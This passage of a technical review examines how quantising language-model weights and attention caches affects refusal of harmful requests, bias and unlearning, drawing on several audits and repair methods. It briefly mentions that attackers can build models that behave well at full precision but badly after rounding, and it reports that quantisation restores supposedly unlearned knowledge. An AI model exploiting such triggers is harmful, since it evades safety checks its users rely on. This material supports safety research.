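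VSRAQ runs only during conversion, so it doesn't slow the finished model. Park and colleagues compared it with AutoRound, which minimises only the output error and was used for the 4-bit results in the table above. For Solar with 4-bit weights, the written-answer score rose from 72.2 with AutoRound to 73.2 with VSRAQ, recovering about 70% of the loss from quantisation. In NVFP4, Solar's score rose from 61.8 to 64.4, recovering 22% of the loss, and Nemotron's rose from 69.1 to 70.9, recovering 40%. Most of the loss remained in both NVFP4 models, which fits Felicio's finding that routing causes only a minority of the flips at 4 bits, although test scores and token flips measure different things.

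ProQuant, the method from Chen and colleagues, corrects the experts' inputs without changing the router's scores. It adjusts the normalisation step before the experts to compensate for their rounding errors, and rescales the router's weights to cancel the adjustment. If one number in a token's vector becomes 10% larger, the program divides the matching router weights by 1.1. With the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B quantised to an average of 1.5 bits, this raised the average score on six tests from 64.8 to 67.3, compared with 80.9 for the original model.

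### Giving experts different bit widths

A converter can also save memory by storing the less important experts in fewer bits. This matters most below 3 bits, where rounding all experts equally becomes very damaging. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Mixtral 8x7B, an MoE model with 47 billion weights. Its average accuracy on eight mostly multiple-choice tests was 72.7% at 16 bits, 70.9% with all experts at 3 bits, and 58.7% at 2 bits. The larger Mixtral 8x22B lost more accuracy, falling from 73.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits and 36.5% at 2 bits.

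It is hard to decide which experts need more bits. One approach favours the experts that the router uses most, since their errors affect more tokens, but usage depends on the task. *Dynamic Expert Quantization for Scalable Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2025) examined one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and listed the ten most-used experts for each of encyclopaedia text, maths problems and code. The three lists had no expert in common. A converter that measured usage on ordinary text could therefore give too few bits to the experts that matter for maths. The paper proposes DynaExq, a system that changes the experts' precision while the model runs, according to the requests it receives.

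Chowdhury and colleagues do nearly the opposite and favour experts that specialise in rare features. In a simplified MoE model, they prove that the router's weights for such experts grow less during training. These experts also produce weaker outputs, so a rounding error of a given size can more easily change the result. The method therefore gives more bits to experts with small router weights. It makes an exception for experts whose own weights vary unusually widely, since rounding them causes larger errors. In Mixtral 8x7B, this exception affected only 11 of 256 experts, but without it, accuracy at an average of 2.5 bits fell from 68.4% to 49.8%.

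The two approaches perform about equally well on Mixtral 8x7B. At an average of 2.5 bits, the method from Chowdhury and colleagues scored 68.4%, and PMQ, which takes usage into account, scored 67.5%. At 2 bits the scores were 62.6% and 62.8%, and at 1.75 bits PMQ led by 1.6 points. These results don't settle whether common or rare experts need more protection. Tests with long written answers might show a clearer difference.

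ProQuant goes further and removes some experts entirely. It gives each expert 0, 2 or 3 bits and limits how many it removes from a layer. Chen and colleagues argue that an expert stored in 1 bit does more harm than a missing one, because the router still selects it and its output is badly distorted. If the expert is missing, the router selects the next-ranked one, which has at least 2 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B at an average of 2 bits, this choice of bit widths scored 74.5 on the six tests, while a version that used 1 bit instead of removing experts scored 68.5. None of the six tests measures refusals, so they would not show whether a removed expert had helped the model decline harmful requests.

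## Whether quantised models refuse differently

In published tests, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits barely changed how often it refused harmful requests. At 4 bits, the effect depended on the model and the conversion method, and some models kept their refusals while others lost most of them. Most of this evidence comes from small dense models, and none of the 8-bit weight tests used FP8. Rounding the attention cache is a separate risk. One model lost almost a third of its refusals with an FP8 cache, even though its weights were unchanged.

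### 8-bit weights

Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. The six models are all dense, have between 1 and 7 billion weights, and come from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Kadadekar ran them in GGUF formats from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and added 11 checkpoints quantised to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. Each combination answered 468 safety prompts, which included plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions that test for false beliefs and social bias. The language model Gemma 3 12B then labelled the replies to harmful requests as refusals or compliance.

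The 8-bit GGUF type, Q8_0, rounds weights to integers, which are evenly spaced, unlike FP8 values. In the four Q8_0 checkpoints, the judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. That is a dozen prompts at most, so the change could easily be due to chance.

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ). They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, across six values from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 2,000 responses from each of the 161 resulting set-ups. Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 8-bit and 4-bit checkpoints can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, meaning those that resist harmful requests well at 16 bits.

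### 4-bit weights

Kadadekar's 4-bit results are much less reassuring and depend heavily on the conversion method. The last column of the table counts checkpoints whose refusal fell by at least 10 points while their quality scores improved or fell by no more than 2 points.

| Format | Checkpoints tested | Largest change in judged refusal (points) | Refusal fell, quality stable |
|---|---|---|---|
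| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 4 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 1 |

The number of bits per weight cannot explain this pattern. Q4_K_M uses about 4.8 and AWQ about 4.2, yet the largest change with AWQ was 20 times the largest with Q4_K_M. Even Q2_K, at about 3.4 bits, changed refusals far less than AWQ or GPTQ.

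The seven AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints in the last column come from four models. The next table shows how much their refusal rates and quality scores changed, in percentage points. The quality score is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches a reference answer's.

| Model | AWQ: refusal | AWQ: quality | GPTQ: refusal | GPTQ: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | +8.3 | −68.2 | +8.5 |
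| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −0.8 | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −1.5 | −12.3 | −0.3 |
| Phi-2 | – | – | −55.5 | +3.2 |

A company that checked only quality would probably have approved all seven. The two 4-bit checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B declined in quality and also refused less often, so a quality test would have caught them. Kadadekar rejected nine of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints, and Qwen2.5-7B appears to be the only model whose AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints both passed.

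Kadadekar also checked whether any quality score could predict safety. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the relationship was positive in some models and negative in others. A rule that predicts safety from quality in one model family can therefore fail in another.

Some of the largest losses may not be due to rounding alone. Llama 3.2 1B gained 8 points of quality when its weights became less precise, which is odd. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints in two others, so differences in software or prompt formatting could have contributed. The two smallest Llama models also account for four of the seven cases.

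Prasad and Pal found much less harm from AWQ. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that succeed. For seven of their nine models, 4-bit rounding left it unchanged or lowered it. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before rounding, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on two dense models. The methods were AWQ, QUIK (which leaves the most sensitive weights unrounded) and two forms of vector quantisation (which stores groups of weights as entries from a shared table). The scores below are the percentage of safe answers to 1,067 difficult questions, as judged by Gemma 2 27B.

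| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

At 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so neither model's results would have predicted the other's well. The table comes from the February 2025 version of the study, which covers 24 settings, and a larger edition covers 66 quantised variants.

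### Three bits and fewer

Safety losses become more common below 4 bits but vary between models. In Kadadekar's audit, direct refusal fell by 13.6 points in the Q3_K_S version of Llama 3.2 1B, 12.3 points in the Q2_K version of Qwen2.5-7B, and 11.4 points in the Q2_K version of Mistral 7B. Kharinaev and colleagues asked five language experts to rate answers from Llama 3.1 8B. With 2-bit QuIP#, unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetitive answers rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. The quantisation method also mattered, since 2-bit AQLM did about as well as 4-bit AWQ on the automatic test for this model.

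Larger and newer models may be more robust to quantisation. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with 27 billion weights, at four precisions. The model refused 97.9% of plainly harmful requests at 16 bits, 97.8% at an average of 5.2 bits, 98.4% at 2.8 bits and 97.7% at 1.1 bits. Over-refusal stayed between 33% and 34%. On Gemma-4-31B, refusal was near 96% at both 4.9 and 2.2 bits.

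The result at 1.1 bits may not show what happens when someone rounds finished weights to 1 bit, because Ferrara groups that checkpoint with models built for very low precision from end to end. The 2.8-bit version, labelled "2-bit", is a more ordinary GGUF conversion that stores sensitive parts at higher precision.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

A model can keep refusing harmful requests while its other answers get worse in ways a refusal test would miss. Ferrara therefore also tested for stereotypes with 320 open-ended requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. One-sentence examples from the 1.1-bit model include generalisations about Jews, women and people from poor neighbourhoods.

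Qwen3.6-27B expressed a stereotype in 23.8% of its answers at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits, as scored by an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Ferrara describes increased bias as the principal side effect of quantisation, but these figures cannot establish that, because the 16-bit original was not given the stereotype test and might express stereotypes just as often.

It is also unclear whether stereotypes increase with further compression. A smaller judge from the Qwen family found far fewer stereotypes, but its rate rose steadily from 4.2% to 7.8%. The independent judge's results were roughly flat overall, with increases in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but not in English or German. Ferrara calls the rise provisional. CEB, a separate test of biased text, offers some support for it, as the independent judge's rate there rose from 13.5% at 5.2 bits to 23.0% at 2.8 bits.

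Reasoning before answering roughly halved Qwen3.6-27B's rate of stereotypes, as measured by the smaller judge, but made little difference for Gemma-4-31B. Multiple-choice tests showed no problem, and Qwen3.6-27B avoided the biased option in about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions at every precision tested.

*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found larger effects on the same BBQ test with three smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. At 3 bits, the models gave stereotypical answers to 6 to 21% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. The study counted changes in answers to individual questions as well as measuring the average score.

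### Why the audits disagree

The four audits differ in several ways at once:

| Audit | Models | Weight formats | Main safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6, up to 7 billion weights | GGUF from Q8_0 to Q2_K; 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Prasad and Pal | 9, from six families | 8-bit GPTQ; 4-bit AWQ | Attack success |
| Kharinaev and colleagues, February 2025 | 2, with 7 and 8 billion weights | 4-bit and 2-bit, four methods | Share of safe answers |
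| Ferrara | 2 main models, 27 and 31 billion weights | GGUF, about 5 bits and below | Refusal and stereotypes |

The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Kadadekar's worst results come from models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and Prasad and Pal's worst result also comes from a 3-billion-weight model. Ferrara's models are newer and about ten times larger, and their refusals hardly changed. The less firmly a model declines a request at 16 bits, the smaller the disturbance needed to make it answer.

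The audits also use different measures. Kadadekar measures refusal and Prasad and Pal measure attack success, so the same change can look serious in the first audit and modest in the second. Suppose a model declines 90 of 100 harmful requests and its 4-bit version declines 70. If 15 of the 20 newly answered requests get a vague or useless reply, refusal has fallen by 20 points but attack success has risen by only 5.

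Even for refusal alone, the result depends on who or what labels the answers. Keyword matching searches for phrases such as "I cannot help", but it can miss an unusually worded refusal or count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then complies. For the Q4_K_M version of Mistral 7B, Kadadekar's keyword and judge-model refusal rates differed by 65 points. The Q3_K_S version of Llama 3.2 1B counts as a hidden failure because its direct refusal rate fell by 13.6 points, but when the judge model labelled the answers, no Q3_K_S checkpoint's refusal rate changed by more than 8.2 points.

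The largest losses in refusal don't depend on a single judge. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of Kadadekar's items and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them. It confirmed all ten cases in which refusal fell while quality stayed stable or nearly so. However, both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes. Kharinaev and colleagues checked their judge against people and found 92% agreement.

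An easy or badly chosen set of prompts can hide a loss of safety. On XSafety, a general set of safety questions, 4-bit AWQ lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share of safe answers by only 0.6 points. Kharinaev and colleagues then selected the questions that GPT-4o rated as more likely than not to prompt a refusal, and removed unclear ones by hand. On this harder set, the share fell by 3.6 points. They also ran SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, on a version of Llama with its refusals removed. This version scored 73.9%, the same as the original. A quantised model could therefore lose all its refusals without its score on such a test changing.

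The calibration text for AWQ and GPTQ may contain few harmful requests or refusals. This could explain why Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints did worse than the GGUF ones, but the audit included only one checkpoint per model and method and didn't vary the calibration text. *Q-resafe* (2025), which proposes a way to repair quantised models, compares different calibration datasets.

Sampling temperature adds another source of variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often refusals change between runs of the same model on 876 harmful prompts, and reports a flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B of 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Someone who compares one answer from the original model with one from the quantised version at a high temperature will therefore see many flips that rounding did not cause. Prasad and Pal found that temperature was the larger risk for vulnerable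 models, and their measure of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1. But rounding and high temperature together were not systematically worse than the sum of their separate effects.

Random changes to the weights might do as much harm as quantisation's rounding errors. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tests this by comparing rounding errors with random changes of the same size.

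### The attention cache

The server's operator sets the precision of the attention cache, so a test of a checkpoint doesn't cover that setting unless the tester used it too.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured how cache precision affects refusals in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They used 1,894 prompts from five sets, including harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a general test of following instructions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison. A separate model classified the answers.

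Xu and colleagues count only changes from refusal to compliance. For a cache with *b* bits,

flip rate = (prompts declined with a 16-bit cache but answered with a *b*-bit cache) / (prompts declined with a 16-bit cache)

If a model declines 80 of 100 requests with a 16-bit cache, then answers 20 of those 80 with a smaller cache, the flip rate is 25%. If it also declines 5 requests it used to answer, its refusal rate falls by only 15 points, from 80% to 65%.

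With vLLM and an FP8 cache, Qwen-2.5-7B had a flip rate of 30.3% in the E5M2 format and 7.1% in E4M3. These percentages match 30 and 7 flips out of 99 original refusals, so the test was probably small, and the 95% confidence interval for the E5M2 result would be about 22% to 40%. The difference is still large enough to give an operator who wants an FP8 cache good reason to choose E4M3.

A simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values had a flip rate of only 0.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of mantissa bits in FP8. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring values are 8 apart in E4M3 and 16 apart in E5M2, whereas an evenly spaced 8-bit grid from −100 to 100 has gaps of about 0.8 throughout. FP8 is more precise than such a grid for tiny numbers, but this cache evidently contains large numbers whose precision matters.

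At lower precision, the results vary enormously between models. These flip rates are for simulated caches on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Cache precision | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 90.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 15.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4-bit | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3-bit | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 91.8% |

Qwen-2.5-7B is the same model that apparently passed Kadadekar's 4-bit weight tests, so robustness to quantised weights doesn't guarantee robustness to a quantised cache.

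Xu and colleagues call these failures silent because ordinary quality measures may not reveal them. This was true of Mistral-7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%. With a 6-bit cache, however, Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity was already 1,803 times the original and its score on following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so even a brief quality check would show that the model was broken in general.

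Severe rounding can also make a model refuse more safe requests and answer more unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B wrongly declined 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe ones it had previously declined. It had become much worse at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones, which a single refusal rate could hide.

### Diagnosing and repairing a quantised cache

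Each key and value in the cache is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. Some channels contain much larger numbers than others, and if all channels share one scale, those with small numbers lose detail. Suppose one channel ranges from −50 to 50 and another from −0.5 to 0.5. A shared 4-bit grid divides the range into 15 steps of about 6.7, so every number in the small channel rounds to the same value. With its own scale, that channel would have steps of about 0.067.

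If refusal depends on the small channels, separate scales should restore it. If it depends on the large ones, separate scales will help much less, because a shared scale already fits those channels. Xu and colleagues use this to diagnose a model in four steps:

1. Quantise the cache of one layer at a time, leaving the others in 16 bits, and count the flips on at least 50 prompts. The layer with the most flips is the critical layer.
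2. Count how many other layers also cause many flips on their own.
3. At the critical layer, compare a single shared scale with a separate scale for each channel, using about 20 prompts. Calculate the per-channel reduction, PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale).
4. Use the PCR and the number of sensitive layers to choose a repair.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, quantising only the first layer's cache to 3 bits was enough to flip 68.8% of refusals. Separate scales would undo 54.5% of those flips (the PCR), leaving about 31% of refusals flipped, so the recommended repair is to keep the first two layers' cache in 16 bits. Gemma-2-9B had a PCR of 100%, so its repair is to give each group of 64 channels its own scale.

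| Model and cache precision | Repair | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | First two layers in 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | Groups of 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | First 15 layers in 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit | Groups of 64 channels | 10.2% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
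| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | Groups of 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |

The claim that the repair recovers "up to 97%" of the loss therefore describes the best cases. All of these figures come from simulated 2- to 4-bit caches, so they don't show how much of Qwen's 30.3% loss with an E5M2 cache the repair would recover. The diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and requires no training. Most repairs in the table enlarge the cache by 3 to 7%, but the one for Phi-3.5-mini enlarges it by 47%.

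Xu and colleagues report that the PCR predicted the right kind of repair for all nine of their main models. In another of their tests, however, grouping channels was the recommended repair for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but it increased Llama's flips by 46% and made no difference to Mistral. Operators would still need to recount refusals after the repair.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes the differences between models to post-training rather than architecture. If that is correct, a new release in the same model family could respond quite differently to the same cache setting.

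### How far the results apply to large FP8 models

None of these audits compares an official FP8 checkpoint of a large MoE model with its 16-bit original on refusal. The attention-cache study includes one MoE model, the 47-billion-parameter Mixtral-8x7B, but keeps its weights in 16 bits. Any estimate for models such as Qwen3-Next or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next must therefore rely on indirect evidence.

The closest evidence for FP8 is Kadadekar's 2.6-point maximum for Q8_0, but FP8 probably changes a model more than Q8_0. An 8-bit integer conversion of Qwen3.8-27B had a fifth of the KL divergence of the official FP8 copy. By Felicio's square-root relation, five times the divergence means about 2.2 times as many token flips. FP8 could therefore change refusals more than the Q8_0 tests suggest, especially on hardware that also rounds the activations. It should still do much less harm than a typical 4-bit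 conversion.

Recent models with hundreds of billions of weights and good safety tuning will probably refuse plainly harmful requests about as often in FP8 as in BF16. Ferrara's 27-billion-weight model kept its refusal rate even at 2.8 bits, and Prasad and Pal found clear harm mainly in the model with the weakest safety. The prediction is less certain for jailbreaks, long conversations and borderline requests, where a smaller change in the model may be enough to switch it between refusing and complying.

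Tests on dense models can't show what happens when rounding sends a token to different experts. In the two small MoE models that Felicio studied, changes in routing accounted for roughly half to two thirds of the token flips at 8 bits. If some experts contribute more to refusals than others, swapping them could change safety behaviour with little effect on average quality. None of the audits tests this, so the effect could be negligible or important.

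The audits also mostly study models quantised after training, so they provide little evidence about the original releases of DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, whose developers trained them with low-precision weights. They are more relevant to the smaller conversions that users make from those releases, because users usually quantise the weights again without further training.

Kadadekar's finding that refusals can change even when quality stays stable applies more widely than the exact percentages. Qwen's "nearly identical" claim for the FP8 copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is therefore weak evidence about that copy's safety.

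## Why rounding changes refusal

There are three main explanations for why rounding changes a model's refusals. Rounding may erase the small weight changes that safety tuning made. Refusal may be so fragile that any disturbance of the same size would weaken it. Or the effect may depend on the particular errors a conversion makes, so that two conversions with equally large errors can change refusals in opposite directions. The most direct test supports the third explanation, but it covers only three dense models with 3 to 4 billion weights, rounded mostly to 4 bits. The evidence from MoE models shows which parts of the model are involved in refusal, but doesn't show how FP8 rounding affects it.

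### Can rounding erase safety tuning?

Safety tuning often changes individual weights only slightly. In the FP8 block from the earlier example, every weight between 0.034 and 0.038 becomes 0.036. If safety tuning moves a weight from 0.0360 to 0.0365, the file stores 0.036 in both cases, so the change is lost. If this happened to nearly every weight, the rounded model would behave as if it had never received safety tuning.

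The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget specific material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With the methods that also protect the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. In one case with the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

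Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Large changes would damage the model's other abilities, so three common unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0001 to 0.0003 in ordinary training of models such as GPT-3 and Llama 3. Most of the methods also train on material the model should keep, which limits the changes further. The original and unlearned weights end up so close that 4-bit rounding often makes them identical.

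Later work supports this account. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) point out that an update survives rounding only if it changes the value a weight rounds to. The steps of an 8-bit integer grid are about a sixteenth as wide as those of a 4-bit grid, which would explain why unlearning usually survives at 8 bits. Larger updates should then survive at 4 bits too. To test this on Llama-2-7B, they froze the original weights, trained small additional matrices at a learning rate of at least 0.0001, and merged them into the weights before rounding. With one unlearning method on the Harry Potter data, the model's recall of the text it was meant to forget stayed near zero at 4 bits.

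Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue instead that unlearning leaves a model in a narrow region where it forgets, and that any small change to the weights can push it out. When they moved the weights in random directions, the measure of forgetting changed much faster than the measure of retained knowledge. This would mean that unlearning is fragile to small weight changes in general, not only to rounding.

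However, their results look more like a return to the original model than random damage. With one unlearning method, 4-bit rounding raised the score for news the model was supposed to forget from 28.9 to 50.1, but it also raised the score for news it was supposed to remember, from 34.2 to 47.7. Random damage would be unlikely to improve a model's memory. Unlearning had lowered both scores, so partly undoing it would raise both.

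Neither explanation makes the failure inevitable. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding of the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updated only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. With this method, the 4-bit model scored 28.3 instead of 50.1 on the forgotten news. *MASC*, from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), also largely kept its effect at 4 bits. Its four scores for remembered material changed by −5.4 to +9.4 points.

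### Why small changes can survive

Even if rounding erases most individual weight changes, their combined effect can survive. Suppose a layer adds up 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and safety tuning raises every weight by 0.0005. The intended change in the sum is 4,096 × 0.0005 = 2.048.

For weights near 0.036, the FP8 steps in our example are 0.004 wide. A weight moves to the next value only if it was within 0.0005 of the border. If the weights are spread evenly between borders, one in eight moves, which is 512 weights, and the other 3,584 stay the same. Each of the 512 moves by a full 0.004, so the sum changes by 512 × 0.004 = 2.048, exactly as intended.

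The coarse 4-bit grid from the earlier example has steps of 0.128. On average, only 16 weights cross a border, but each moves by 0.128, so the total is again 2.048. With so few crossings, the total depends much more on chance. The last column of the table gives this variation as one standard deviation.

| Change per weight | Format | Weights that move, out of 4,096 | Typical variation |
|---|---|---|---|
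| 0.0005 | FP8 | 512 | ±21 |
| 0.0005 | 4-bit | 16 | ±4 |
| 0.00005 | FP8 | 51 | ±7 |
| 0.00005 | 4-bit | 1.6 | ±1.3 |

Rounding can therefore preserve a widespread change while erasing a much smaller one, especially at 4 bits. The calculation underestimates the loss in 4-bit formats because it assumes that weights are evenly spread. If most weights in a block are close to zero and the nearest rounding boundary is at 0.064, very few can cross it, so more of the change is lost.

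Rounding may erase some safety tuning, which could explain why some audits found fewer refusals, but erasure can't explain why some 4-bit models refuse more than their originals. If erasure were the main cause, rounding should make models refuse less, as they did before safety tuning, but Ferrara's Qwen3.6-27B kept its refusals at 2.8 bits.

### Separating the size of an error from its pattern

Refusal is plausibly fragile, because the first few words of a reply often determine whether the rest is a refusal, and a small disturbance there could change the whole answer. But earlier studies of random weight changes disagree about how much harm such changes do. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a November 2026 study by Ege Kaya, cites one that found average safety stable when the changes stay below a certain size. Another found that random noise causes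 fewer flips than real 4-bit rounding, and that the weakest refusals flip first. Attackers can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding, so the pattern of errors can matter, at least in principle.

Kaya tested whether it matters in ordinary conversions of three dense models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit format uses evenly spaced values with a separate scale for every 64 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The study has two settings:

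- In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. This tests whether it continues a harmful answer that someone else began.
- In the free start, it receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and writes the whole reply itself.

The original and rounded models answered the same prompts, always choosing the most probable token. A larger language model then judged whether each reply complied with the prompt.

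An 8-bit version of each model provided a baseline. In the forced start, at most 35% of its replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed for 3.0 to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model. Random sampling didn't cause these differences, because running the original model twice gave identical text. Changes towards and away from compliance nearly cancelled out, so the overall compliance rate moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Counting label changes alone would therefore have made the 8-bit versions look much less reliable than their overall rates do.

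At 4 bits, the overall rate moved clearly in two cases. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Model | Continues a harmful reply (forced start) | Complies with a jailbreak prompt (free start) | Refuses a harmless request worded like a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

In the forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 2.8 to 9.8 points. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without seeing which version had written which reply. By these labels, Qwen's increase was 19.4 points, with a much wider interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The replies were limited to 128 tokens, which cut many of them off just as they began to comply. Kaya counted such replies as harmful,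 while the judge usually counted a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself. This probably explains most of the gap between the two estimates.

Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction. Its 4-bit version complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so the lower compliance doesn't mean it became better at recognising harmful requests. Kaya had not planned the comparison on jailbreak-style harmless requests, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Refusals of ordinary safe requests hardly changed. When Kaya forced the replies to the jailbreak prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", the difference in compliance nearly disappeared, so rounding seems to have changed mainly how Llama began its replies.

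### Mirrored, shuffled and random errors

Kaya then changed the original weights in ways that matched the size of the 4-bit errors but not their pattern. The small block from the introduction had rounding errors of −0.01, −0.02 and −0.05, which can illustrate the method:

1. A mirrored version reverses the signs, giving +0.01, +0.02 and +0.05.
2. A shuffled version assigns the same errors to different weights, for example −0.05, −0.01 and −0.02.
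3. A random version replaces them with noise of the same overall size.
4. Scaled versions use half or twice the real errors, so the first error becomes −0.005 or −0.02.

Kaya stored all these versions in 16 bits, so any change in behaviour came from the altered weights. As a check, adding the real errors to the 16-bit weights reproduced both of the original results closely. The table shows the change in harmful answers or compliance, in percentage points:

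| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit conversion | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The direction of each change depended mainly on the particular rounding errors. Shuffled and random errors of the same size did not reproduce the effect of the real conversion, with average changes of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both indistinguishable from zero. Reversing the errors reversed the direction of the change, although neither mirrored result is conclusive alone. The effect also grew almost in proportion to the size of the real error.

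Llama's fragility still explains part of the result. Individual shuffled and random versions shifted its refusals by anywhere from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so its refusals are sensitive to disturbances of this size. The real errors shifted refusals in a more consistent direction than random ones did.

Llama may also have a general tendency to refuse more after rounding. Compliance fell by an average of 4.8 points in its three shuffled versions, nearly half the real change. An MXFP4 conversion reduced compliance by 16.0 points, even though its errors were almost unrelated to those of the main 4-bit version (their cosine similarity was 0.07, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same pattern). Kaya estimates that up to a third of the main result for Llama does not reverse when the errors are reversed.

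Other conversion methods produced different results at similar bit widths. AWQ increased Qwen's harmful answers by 4.8 points but hardly affected Llama. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M caused no clear change in either model, which agrees with Kadadekar's finding that Q4_K_M was much safer than AWQ or GPTQ. Two audits of the same model can therefore produce different results if they use different conversions.

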